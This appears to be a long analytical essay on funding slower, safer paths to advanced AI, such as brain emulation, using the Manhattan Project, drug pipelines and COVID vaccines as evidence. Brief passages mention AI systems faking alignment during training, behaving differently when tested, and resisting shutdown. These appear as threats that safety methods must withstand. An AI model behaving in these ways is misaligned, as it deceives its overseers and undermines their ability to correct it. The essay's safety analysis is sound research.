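The American project to build an atomic bomb is a famous example of developing several approaches at once. In May 1942 James Conant, one of its scientific administrators, listed five ways of making the material for a bomb. Three, the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic methods, separated the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The other two made plutonium in reactors, using either graphite or heavy water. Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), reports that Conant considered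 all five about equally likely to work and estimated that taking them all to production would cost $500 million. He feared that dropping any one of them might cause a serious delay, at a time when Germany seemed likely to be ahead.

The order of preference changed as work went on. The US Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* describes the centrifuge as an early favourite. By autumn 1942, however, an experimental machine had achieved only 60 per cent of the separation that theory predicted, and the project's leaders left centrifuges out of their production plans. Scherer notes that the centrifuge later became the preferred method for low-income countries, so its failure in 1942 did not show that it could never work.

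That November a review committee judged that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success. The committee doubted that the electromagnetic method could work at full scale, and the method survived largely because Conant insisted on it. He argued that the gaseous diffusion plant would have to be complete before it could supply enough uranium for a bomb, while an electromagnetic plant could start producing as soon as engineers installed the first units. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 electromagnetic separation process wins approval* records that the electromagnetic plant was the only one making fully enriched uranium until the end of 1946. If the leaders had funded only gaseous diffusion, they would have had no plant making fully enriched uranium during the war.

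Four routes eventually reached production, but only three had been on Conant's list. The fourth was thermal diffusion, which the leaders had passed over at the start. Lenfle describes how it came back. By the spring of 1944, neither uranium plant was enriching uranium enough, and tests then showed that the bomb design planned for plutonium would not work. The project still had a design for a uranium bomb, but not enough enriched uranium to use it.

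Lenfle concludes from the Manhattan Project that managers of parallel approaches can combine them, shift resources between them or add new ones, as well as pick a winner. The project began by treating its three uranium enrichment processes as rivals but ended up running them in sequence. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory, had suggested using one of them, thermal diffusion, for a first, slight enrichment. He also moved most of the laboratory's resources to a bomb design that a small group had been developing as a backup.

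The project cost far more than Conant's estimate, which came to about $100 million for each route. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at $512 million for the gaseous diffusion plant and $478 million for the electromagnetic plant. The thermal diffusion plant, which the leaders had once rejected, cost $16 million.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that experts can rank new technologies badly even when they know the field well. It is weaker evidence that parallel development is usually worthwhile, because people remember the project for having succeeded. It also had almost unlimited money and leaders who could move staff and materials from one route to another. Its uranium processes were easy to combine because they all produced the same material. Brain emulations and interpretable AI systems have no such common product, and a safety funder may want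 to prevent ideas from passing between them and the leading path. The project's purpose was also different, since it used parallel work to obtain a dangerous technology sooner.

### When a backup fails for the same reason

The formula above assumes that each approach succeeds or fails independently of the others. The two-stage example in the previous section made a similar assumption, so the substitute was both viable and needed 6 per cent of the time. With a net gain of 480 from the substitute, the study was worth 27.8.

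Suppose now that the slower path is an interpretable architecture, and that there is a 0.2 chance of an obstacle that affects both paths. For instance, people may be unable to judge whether any system much more capable than themselves is trustworthy, even if they can read its reasoning. This obstacle would make the leading path unsafe and the slower path useless. Without it, the leading path has a 0.125 chance of being unsafe and the slower path has a 0.25 chance of being viable. The overall chances are still 0.3 that the leading path is unsafe and 0.2 that the slower path is viable, but the chance that the slower path is both needed and viable is only 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.25 = 2.5 per cent. When the leading path proves unsafe, the slower path is viable only about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before. The study is therefore worth 11 instead of 27.8.

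A funder needs to estimate how likely the slower path is to work *if the leading path has failed*. This depends on why the leading path failed. An expert who estimated each path's chance of success separately would miss this connection.

A backup can also be worth more if it is more likely to work when the leading path fails. If the slower path were viable only when the leading path was unsafe, the study would be worth 0.2 × 480 − 1 = 95. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that some scientific problems have only one right method, so the failure of one approach makes another more likely to be correct. For example, if neural networks stalled because they lacked some mechanism that brains have, the stall would be evidence that brain research was worth pursuing.

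Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for shared weaknesses among methods for making AI safe. They begin by noting that if ten safety methods each fail 10 per cent of the time, and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance of complete failure is still 10 per cent.

Dung and Mai then compare seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims during training. Feedback from people, feedback from other AI systems, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Two less conventional proposals have the fewest weaknesses. One is "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The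 other is iterated amplification, in which people repeatedly break hard tasks into easier ones that AI systems can learn. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results. Most of the methods are also ways to improve the leading path rather than replace it.

However, the methods least likely to fail alongside the leading path may also be the ones that developers are least willing to use. Dung and Mai expect both of the unusual proposals to have a high "safety tax", meaning that they would perform much worse or require much more money or effort. Private laboratories are unlikely to accept this, because they would risk falling behind. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded programmes could develop these methods instead, and that some methods are worth keeping in reserve in case, for example, AI systems begin to resist being shut down.

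### Would companies choose different paths anyway?

Outside funding is more necessary if competition leads companies to try similar approaches, and Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it probably does. In their model, two research teams each choose a project from a range of possibilities. The more similar the projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the best result, while the team that produces it takes the whole reward. Under these conditions, the teams choose projects that are more alike than is best for society.

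Suppose two companies compete for a prize and split it if both succeed. A popular method has a 50 per cent chance of working, and if it works for one company, it works for the other. An unusual method costs the same and has an independent 30 per cent chance. If both companies use the popular method, the problem gets solved half the time and each company expects 25 per cent of the prize. If one switches to the unusual method, the chance of a solution rises to 65 per cent. But the company that switches expects only 22.5 per cent of the prize, while its rival expects 42.5 per cent. Neither company wants to switch, although society would be better off if one did.

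In the same paper, Dasgupta and Maskin find that competition can lead companies to spend too much on winning and to take excessive risks. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, a study of a similar problem, also finds that some duplication is useful but that competing companies may duplicate too much. Total research spending in a field can therefore be too high even when the approaches are too similar.

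This describes AI fairly well, since many companies are spending heavily on one method. But Dasgupta and Maskin warn that similar projects do not by themselves prove a market failure. Companies may all train neural networks because that method is far better than the alternatives. In the example, if the unusual method had a 1 per cent chance of working, switching to it would raise the chance of a solution only from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent, which would not justify much extra cost. The argument for outside funding is strongest when a path is promising enough to be useful to society but not enough for any one company to choose it.

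### When one of the successes may be dangerous

In Nelson's example, the Air Force could wait for all the prototypes, compare them and finish developing the best one. No funder of a slower path to AI has that much control, because other people fund the leading path and can deploy each product as soon as it works.

Suppose everyone adopts whichever path finishes first. The leading path has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a perfectly safe slower path has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first. Funding the slower path then reduces the chance of an unsafe outcome only from 30 to 27 per cent. If somebody could hold back the leading path until both were ready, the risk could fall to zero. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the ability to wait. A research grant does not provide that ability, and a head start for the leading path makes it harder to obtain.

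Success with more than one approach can also do harm. A second good fighter design at worst wastes money. But if two paths to powerful AI each have an independent 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, and people use both, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 51 per cent. Funding another path improves safety only if that path is likely to be safer than the leading one and to replace it, or if it can help control the AI that the leading path produces.

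Nelson's argument applies best to early studies, which are cheap and do not produce a powerful system. In the pessimistic version of the two-stage example, a viable substitute was ready and adopted only one time in ten, and a single study was worth 1.88. Suppose a funder could study several slower paths, each with an independent 0.2 chance of being viable, and the same one-in-ten condition applied to all of them. The funder would do best to run five studies, with a combined value of about 4.7, and would still pay to develop only one path. If all the slower paths were exposed to the shared obstacle described earlier, only one study would be worthwhile, with a value of 0.2.

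A funder with money for two studies should look for paths with different weaknesses. If the chances of success are similar, studying brain emulation and an interpretable architecture would offer better protection than studying two similar interpretable designs. Doing the studies one after another might avoid having to pay for the second, but it could also use up years needed for full development.

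## What do drug pipelines show about the value of backups?

The earlier examples used invented probabilities, but drug companies have real ones because they have tested thousands of compounds in stages and have to disclose many of the results. They often develop several drugs for the same disease, so economists can measure how much less a company loses from a failure when it has another drug in reserve.

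### How companies test drugs

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and in animals. If the results are good, it tests the drug in people in three phases. Phase I looks mainly for toxic effects. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works. It may involve several hundred people with the disease, some of whom receive a placebo or the existing treatment instead. Phase III makes the same kind of comparison in a much larger group. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug can go on sale. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2014), in *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development*, put the whole process at 4 to 16 years.

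Each phase of drug testing gives a company the option to pay for the next. Late trials cost the most, so a company can start testing many drugs and pay for large trials of only a few. At the end of 2010, GlaxoSmithKline had 34 projects in phase I, 56 in phase II and 36 in phase III, and another 21 awaiting approval or already approved. During the 1990s, drug companies increasingly valued such projects as options, often using decision trees.

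Most drugs fail, but estimates of how many differ widely. Ding and colleagues cite figures suggesting that 80 per cent of the drugs that enter phase II do not pass it. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) relies on a study in which 32 per cent of drugs in phase II went on to phase III and only 16 per cent won approval. In *Valuing R&D Projects in a Portfolio*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2007) calculated that a drug in phase II has, on average across all diseases, a 60 per cent chance of getting through both phase II and phase III. They counted only completed trials, which may explain part of the difference.

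The value of a backup depends heavily on the assumed success rate. A company with two independent drugs in phase II has an 84 per cent chance of at least one success if each drug has a 60 per cent chance, but only a 29 per cent chance if each has a 16 per cent chance.

### What a company loses when a drug fails

Girotra and colleagues studied how much a drug is worth to a company that is also developing others. Companies don't publish such figures, so the researchers used share prices. When a drug fails in phase III, the fall in the company's share price shows roughly how much investors had thought the drug was worth. Ding and colleagues report that Girotra's team found 132 such failures between 1994 and 2004. Pfizer had 19 of them, and the median company had 6.5.

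This kind of research is called an event study. The researchers estimate how the shares would have moved without the news, for example from their usual relationship with the whole market. Suppose a company is worth $20 billion and its shares normally move in line with the market. If the market falls by 2 per cent on the day of the announcement and the shares fall by 12 per cent, the researchers attribute the extra 10 per cent, or $2 billion, to the failed drug. News can leak early or take several days to affect the share price fully, so Girotra and colleagues included the days around each announcement on which trading was unusually heavy. They also repeated the estimate with three models of how the shares would otherwise have moved.

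When a drug fails, the company's market value falls by less than a successful drug would be worth, because investors have already allowed for the chance of failure. If a drug would be worth $10 billion once approved and investors give it a 40 per cent chance of approval, its failure should lower the company's market value by $4 billion.

A backup reduces this loss because the company may still end up with a drug for the same disease. The supplement to the study gives failure rates for 94 diseases, including Alzheimer's. An Alzheimer's drug in phase III fails with probability 0.636, and one in phase II fails with probability 0.76, counting failures in either phase II or phase III. If a company has two independent phase II drugs, the chance that both fail is 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 42 per cent. The table shows what happens when a company with two such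 drugs also has a phase III drug that fails.

| Backups in phase II | Chance of at least one success before the phase III failure | Chance afterwards | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 per cent | 0 | 36 |
| One | 52 per cent | 24 per cent | 28 |
| Two | 63 per cent | 42 per cent | 21 |

The backups would also take longer to reach the market. If that delay makes them worth 30 per cent less, the company with two backups loses the equivalent of about 26 points from the failure instead of 21. The study's own model accounts for the delay by discounting later drugs.

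Share prices fitted this reasoning. Girotra and colleagues found that a drug was worth less to a company that had other projects for the same market, so the company lost less when the drug failed. That smaller loss is a benefit of the backups, which work like insurance. In the table, two backups raise the company's chance of having a drug from 36 to 63 per cent, so each individual drug matters less.

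They also found that a drug was worth less when the company had a build-up of projects needing the same development resources. A likely reason is that the failure of one project frees scarce staff and equipment for the others. The same could happen with slower paths to AI. Two projects that need the same few specialists would delay each other, so a second project would add less protection than we would expect from its budget.

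The study does not show that backups are worth their cost, because it leaves out the money a company has already spent developing them by the time a drug fails. Girotra and colleagues state that it gives no advice on how many backups to fund. They also leave out the size of each drug's market, because good estimates are hard to get, and they assume that every drug at the same stage for the same disease has the same chance of failing. Some of the rates come from small samples. The rate for Alzheimer's drugs in phase III is based on 22 compounds, and where a disease had fewer than four completed trials in a phase, they substituted the average for all diseases.

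### When one failure predicts another

Girotra and colleagues also assumed that drugs fail independently, because they lacked the data to estimate how failures are related. That assumption is doubtful for Alzheimer's disease, where many companies bet on the theory that clumps of protein called amyloid plaques drive the disease. If two phase II drugs depend on a theory that has an even chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 42 per cent to 36 per cent, even though each drug's own chance of success is unchanged.

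Safety failures can have a shared cause too. Krieger describes an analysis of 142 projects at the drug company AstraZeneca. About half of the safety failures in clinical trials were related to the biological target the drug was meant to act on, and the other half came from unintended effects elsewhere in the body. A backup aimed at the same target would probably share the target-related problems but might avoid the unintended effects.

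Krieger's own study looks at how companies respond when a rival's drug fails. It covers drugs in phase II between 1997 and 2014 and groups rivals by whether their drugs treated the same disease and whether they used the same technology, meaning that they acted on the same target in the same way. When a rival's failed drug shared both the disease and the technology, companies more than doubled their rate of abandoning their own projects. If it shared only the technology, the rate rose by 18 per cent. If it shared only the disease, the rate did not change on average, but companies with few competitors became less likely to quit, presumably because they now expected a larger share of the market.

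In 2018, for example, Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's result. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Two similar drugs may fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this in several ways and concluded that it did not explain the results. The results still show only what companies believed, and companies can draw the wrong lesson. When an Eli Lilly Alzheimer's drug that targeted amyloid failed in 2016, the company's shares fell by 10.5 per cent in a day, and many people saw the failure as a blow to the whole approach. But two later drugs that remove amyloid won full approval in the United States.

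Krieger's results support the earlier advice to choose backups with different weaknesses. When a rival's project failed, companies whose projects used a different technology usually saw no reason to abandon them.

### Do companies treat research as an option?

Rita McGrath, who co-wrote a reply to Adner and Levinthal, had earlier looked for option-like behaviour in drug research. In *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, McGrath and Nerkar (2004) studied the patents of 31 large drug companies from 1979 to 1995. A first patent in a new technical area might be luck, so they counted a second as a deliberate investment in an option. The companies took out 7,654 first patents in new areas and followed 4,013 of them with a second.

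Three patterns matched what the researchers expected from option reasoning. Companies were more likely to take out a second patent if the first covered a wide range of possible uses, which suggests that the chance of large gains attracted them. They were less likely to do so if they had already entered many other new areas. They were more likely to do so when competitors were active in the area, although this effect weakened as the area became crowded.

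This is weak evidence that the companies were reasoning about options. Any investor would prefer a patent with more uses, and companies may follow their rivals out of imitation or because a discovery has made the area easier to work in. McGrath and Nerkar acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that their measure of scope is crude. They also don't examine whether companies abandoned their options at the right time. However, the third pattern fits the earlier argument that competition draws companies towards similar projects.

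The story of aprepitant, a drug that Merck developed for depression, gives better evidence about stopping. A 2003 *Wall Street Journal* article, which Girotra and colleagues reprint as an example of their data, describes the project. In 1998 a trial with 213 patients found that aprepitant worked much better than a placebo. A later trial, intended to find the right dose, found that no dose worked much better than a placebo. Merck carried on, testing a second compound that worked in the same way, with good results, and building a brain-scanning system to check that aprepitant was reaching its target. It gave up on the drug as an antidepressant in November 2003, after another large trial failed.

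The article suggests that Merck may have continued mainly because it had few other good drugs, with only three more in large-scale testing. This is one journalist's reading of one case, but it points to a benefit that the decision trees leave out. A funder or government might find it easier to give up on a failing approach if it has an alternative. Similarly, a credible slower path to AI could make it easier to restrain the leading path, even before the slower path was finished.

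Merck also found that aprepitant prevented nausea, and began selling it for chemotherapy patients. Early sales were only 0.1 per cent of the company's American total. Companies neither advance nor formally drop some phase II drugs, which Krieger calls "zombie projects". Even an industry with scheduled trials therefore has the problem that Adner and Levinthal describe.

### How a drug's value changes by stage

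*Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2026) uses share prices to estimate what drugs are worth at stages from discovery to approval. Suppose investors think approval is 90 per cent likely, and a company's market value rises by $200 million when the FDA approves the drug. The market value already included 90 per cent of what the approved drug is worth, so the rise is the other 10 per cent and the approved drug must be worth about $2 billion. To value the drug at an earlier stage, the paper multiplies this figure by the chance of reaching approval from that stage and discounts it for the wait.

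| Average drug | Smaller companies | Largest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Value once approved | $2.16 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Share of candidates that win approval | 6.6 per cent | 8.5 per cent |
| Value at discovery, before development costs | $88 million | $1.13 billion |
| Expected development cost | $38 million | $305 million |
| Net value at discovery | $50 million | $824 million |

Aryal and colleagues trust the figures for smaller companies more than those for large ones, because news about one drug at a large company can change what investors think of its other drugs, and because the large-company estimates failed a check based on announcements that early projects had ended.

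The expected development cost is low because companies drop most candidates before the expensive trials. Ding and colleagues report that bringing one drug to the point of launch can cost close to $500 million. A company that committed to spending this much on every candidate would lose money on average, since the typical candidate at a smaller company has an expected value of only $88 million before costs. If the company can stop development early, the same candidate is worth $50 million. These estimates from a real industry show the same saving from staged decisions as the invented example of the slower path.

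An option can be worth little even when its potential payoff is large. An approved cancer drug from a smaller company is worth $6.6 billion, about three times the average, but the expected cost of developing one is $208 million. At discovery, its net value is $47 million, slightly less than an average drug's. The cost of full development can likewise offset most of the benefit of safe AI, even if that benefit is very large, as people who argue for a slower path often stress.

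These are values to investors. Aryal and colleagues also consider how governments could support drugs whose benefit to society is larger than their profit. They find that public money achieves more at discovery than after approval, because a drug is far cheaper to buy at that stage and its prospects are most uncertain. But a government that buys a drug at discovery still has to find someone to run and pay for the trials. One solution they discuss is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price if somebody develops the drug successfully.

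### COVID-19 vaccines as social insurance

Governments used early funding and advance purchases during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the American programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six main vaccine candidates, two from each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA, which gives cells the instructions for making a viral protein. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, while Novavax and Sanofi–GSK used the protein itself. The US government committed more than $10 billion to development, manufacturing and advance orders.

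Much of this money paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be useless, but waiting for the results would have added months to the pandemic. In terms of Nelson's fighter example, the government put a very high value on avoiding delay, so it was willing to develop the candidates in parallel and start the expensive final stage of each one early.

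The FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020 and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in February 2021, but did not authorise Novavax's until July 2022. AstraZeneca's vaccine was important in many other countries but was never authorised in the United States. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate their vaccine after it produced a weak immune response in older people, and it never reached American patients. The FDA later restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of rare blood clots.

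No regulator had licensed a messenger RNA vaccine for any disease before 2020, yet the two messenger RNA candidates finished first. A government that had funded only more established technologies would have waited longer. But all six candidates in the programme trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein, so they would probably all have failed if immunity to that protein had given little protection.

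In hindsight the government could have saved several billion dollars by buying only the two winners, but that doesn't make the other purchases a mistake, any more than a year without a fire makes fire insurance a mistake. An earlier vaccine saved lives and let businesses reopen, and the manufacturers could collect only a small part of that benefit through the price of a dose. They would therefore have built less capacity in advance with their own money, just as a company would spend too little on a slower path to AI.

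### How far the comparison with AI holds

The evidence from drugs and vaccines supports three general claims: a second approach reduces the loss when the first one fails, it does so better if it uses a different technology, and the right to stop makes long shots affordable. This evidence is harder to apply to AI because the drug industry has institutions that AI mostly lacks.

A drug trial has an endpoint chosen in advance, such as survival after five years, and a control group. Independent boards can review results partway through and end a trial that is harming patients. Researchers on a slower path to AI can also set technical targets in advance, but they have no agreed test for whether a highly capable system is safe to rely on. A drug also works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, while an AI system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

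Drug developers also have base rates, although sources disagree about them. There is no similar record of attempts at whole brain emulation. The 6.6 per cent approval rate describes small-company drugs that went through a well-understood process, and it could be far too high or far too low for brain emulation. If it were used as the chance that a slower path is viable, the study in the two-stage example would be worth 8.5, well above its cost. The value would fall to slightly below zero if a viable substitute were ready and adopted only one time in ten.

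Drugs and AI differ most in what happens after a failure. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and a company can withdraw one that turns out to be harmful, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx. Doctors then prescribe something else. AI developers in the United States and Europe generally do not need a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and withdrawing a model is much harder once other people have copies of it.

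Many drugs also fail because they don't work, so nobody wants to buy them. A dangerous AI system could still be profitable, like a drug that works well for its buyers but harms people who never took it. The share-price evidence is therefore more useful for valuing insurance against a stall on the leading path than for valuing insurance against danger.

When a drug fails in a trial, the company and its investors bear most of the financial loss. IQVIA's *How Clinical Trial Results Impact Biopharma Valuations*, an analysis of more than 1,500 trials by smaller companies, found that share prices fell by an average of 7 per cent after bad results in phase I, 16 per cent in phase II and 22 per cent in phase III. The damage can be worse for a company with no other drug to fall back on. In March 2026 Theravance lost 26 per cent of its market value in a day, halved its workforce and ended its research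 after its only remaining drug failed in phase III, according to BioWorld. BioSpace's *The 5 Most Painful Clinical Trial Failures of 2025* reports that another company, iTeos, closed after a cancer drug failed.

Drug companies therefore have a strong reason of their own to develop backups. AI developers have a similar reason to prepare for a stall, which would hurt their revenue. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Share prices would not reflect the value of that protection either, since shareholders can lose no more than their investment.

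AI developers would also find it harder than drug companies to learn from rivals. Drug companies have to register their trials publicly, and investors and competitors watch for the results. An AI company that abandons an unusual design can often keep quiet about it, so another team may spend years repeating the attempt. A funder of slower paths could correct this by requiring its grantees to report failures. If publishing them widely might help the leading path, grantees could report them only to each other.

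Of the cases considered here, the vaccine programme is the most similar to a slower path to AI, because a government paid for protection that companies would not have provided on the same scale. But the government only had to get a vaccine made, since the FDA could already keep an unsafe one off the market and millions of people were waiting for a safe one.

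## What would brain emulation cost, and could it arrive in time?

Nobody has yet emulated a brain of any size, so a funder has to estimate the cost and timing of whole brain emulation from its separate steps. One recent estimate is that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and could be running by the late 2040s if the work goes well. Many forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner, and once it arrives, an emulation may no longer be useful as a substitute.

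### How researchers would copy a brain

The first step is to record the brain at work. Electrodes can time a neuron's signals to the millisecond, but they reach only hundreds or thousands of cells. Researchers can also genetically alter neurons to glow when active, then film them through a microscope. This records up to a million cells in a mouse, but only about 20 times a second. Schons calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times what filming now provides. A human brain would need 17 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

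Mapping the connectome destroys the brain, because technicians have to slice it before photographing it with an electron microscope. The pictures show individual connections but reveal little about which proteins they contain, and those proteins affect how strongly one neuron influences another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to up to twenty times its normal size. An ordinary light microscope can then make out the connections, and coloured labels can mark particular proteins.

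Software traces each neuron through the images. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people must find and correct these errors. Schons reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, proofreading the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million people a year. A mouse connectome has become plausible mainly because AI is taking over this work. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80, and the non-profit E11 Bio is developing protein labels that give each neuron its own colour code.

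Finally, modellers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of adjustable values, which the modellers set by comparing the model's activity with the recordings.

### Progress from worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recorded activity | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half the neurons, for minutes | Zigzag crawling |
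| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80 per cent of the brain | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | Up to a million neurons | Part of the visual cortex |
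| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly without proofreading | Tiny samples from patients | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The worm C. elegans shows that a wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 and still have no faithful emulation. The best model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the roughly 300 neurons and reproduces one style of crawling. Recording is difficult because the worm's head swings quickly and its body bends. When researchers activated the worm's neurons and watched how others responded, signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would probably take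 recordings from 8,400 worms.

The main advances of 2026 have come from work on flies. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, with 125 million connections. Reconstructing the 166,700 neurons took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account by MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the project. That is about half an hour per neuron, in line with Schons's figure. Because the neck was intact, researchers can now trace signals from the eyes to the legs.

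In March, the start-up Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims less. Every 15 milliseconds, the program activates sensory neurons according to what the virtual body touches or tastes. It then calculates how activity spreads through a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Separate controllers, trained to walk by imitating real flies, turn those commands into movement.

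The simulated fly finds food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. However, the team chose by hand how strongly the command neurons affect the body. Vision has almost no influence on behaviour, and the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones. Eon Systems warns against treating the fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The brain model behind it is still good evidence that wiring explains some simple behaviours, because its predictions about feeding matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

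At the human scale, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons in 2024. The simulation tested computing capacity and did not reproduce anyone's mind. The team guessed the wiring from one researcher's brain scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. On 14,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI, the model took 120 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

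### The price of a map and of an emulation

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Connectomes of small animals such as flies and fish now cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for around $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), which summarizes the material behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, shows the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a mouse map would cost $70 million and a human one $86 billion.

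Estimates for the mouse brain have already fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion, and thought the project could take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, although the same essay elsewhere gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions. In both cases Schons assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading.

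For the first map of a human brain, Schons multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion. Faster microscopes could make it much cheaper. One of the best current expansion methods images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Other light microscopes already collect data 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail to trace the connections. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary detail, 16,000 microscopes could scan a brain in a year. At $175,000–250,000 each, they would cost $3–4 billion. The images would fill more than two billion terabytes. Even after compression to about a hundredth of that size, a year of ordinary cloud storage would cost around $5 billion, though a project could save money by buying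 its own equipment.

Mapping is only part of the work. Schons gives the following budgets and dates for whole emulations, with each stage depending on success in the one before.

| Emulation | Cost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | About $100 million | In 3 to 8 years |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and says costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The human budget is less than the $100 billion that the simple extrapolation gives for the map alone, so it depends on scanning becoming much cheaper. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, gave similar dates, with a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Anton Arkhipov, a scientist at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report.

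These stages can be treated as a compound option, with the fly or fish project as the premium. That project would cost perhaps a hundredth as much as full development, or less, but it would still be a big increase in funding for a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades.

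### Running one emulation

Schons estimates that a human emulation made of the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. With more realistic neurons, which have several compartments, a program that updated every connection 10,000 times a second would need at least 200,000 GPUs for the arithmetic alone. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so the program can avoid most of this work by updating a connection only when a signal arrives. Memory then becomes the limit, because the machine must still store the state of every connection. A reasonable range is 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were the standard for AI in 2023.

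At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. They could run the emulation at one to about five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost $8,000–40,000, compared with about $200 for a highly paid human expert. The same chips could run hundreds or thousands of copies of a leading AI model. If all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 equal about 40 million H100s, 1 per cent of them could run only 20 emulations.

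Running an emulation much faster than a human brain is also difficult. The chips must exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At ten times human speed, they have 10 microseconds for each step, but the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11. At a hundred times human speed, sending a single message across the network would take up the entire step. On present hardware, the four-year lead that Salamon imagined would therefore provide at most about twenty years of working time, rather than four thousand.

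Cheaper approximations may be possible. The brain's useful computation probably requires much less computing power than simulating its cells, and engineers could train an ordinary neural network to imitate an emulation. However, they would have to show that the imitation kept behaving like the emulated person over months, and it would lack some of what made the original an emulation.

### Why the rules of learning may matter more than the scan

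A connectome describes a brain at one moment, but in a living brain, connections strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days. Most brain models leave out these changes. A person emulated with such a model might respond sensibly for a few seconds or minutes but could not form lasting memories. This would be a serious fault in a substitute for advanced AI, because the substitute would have to learn new facts and work on problems for months.

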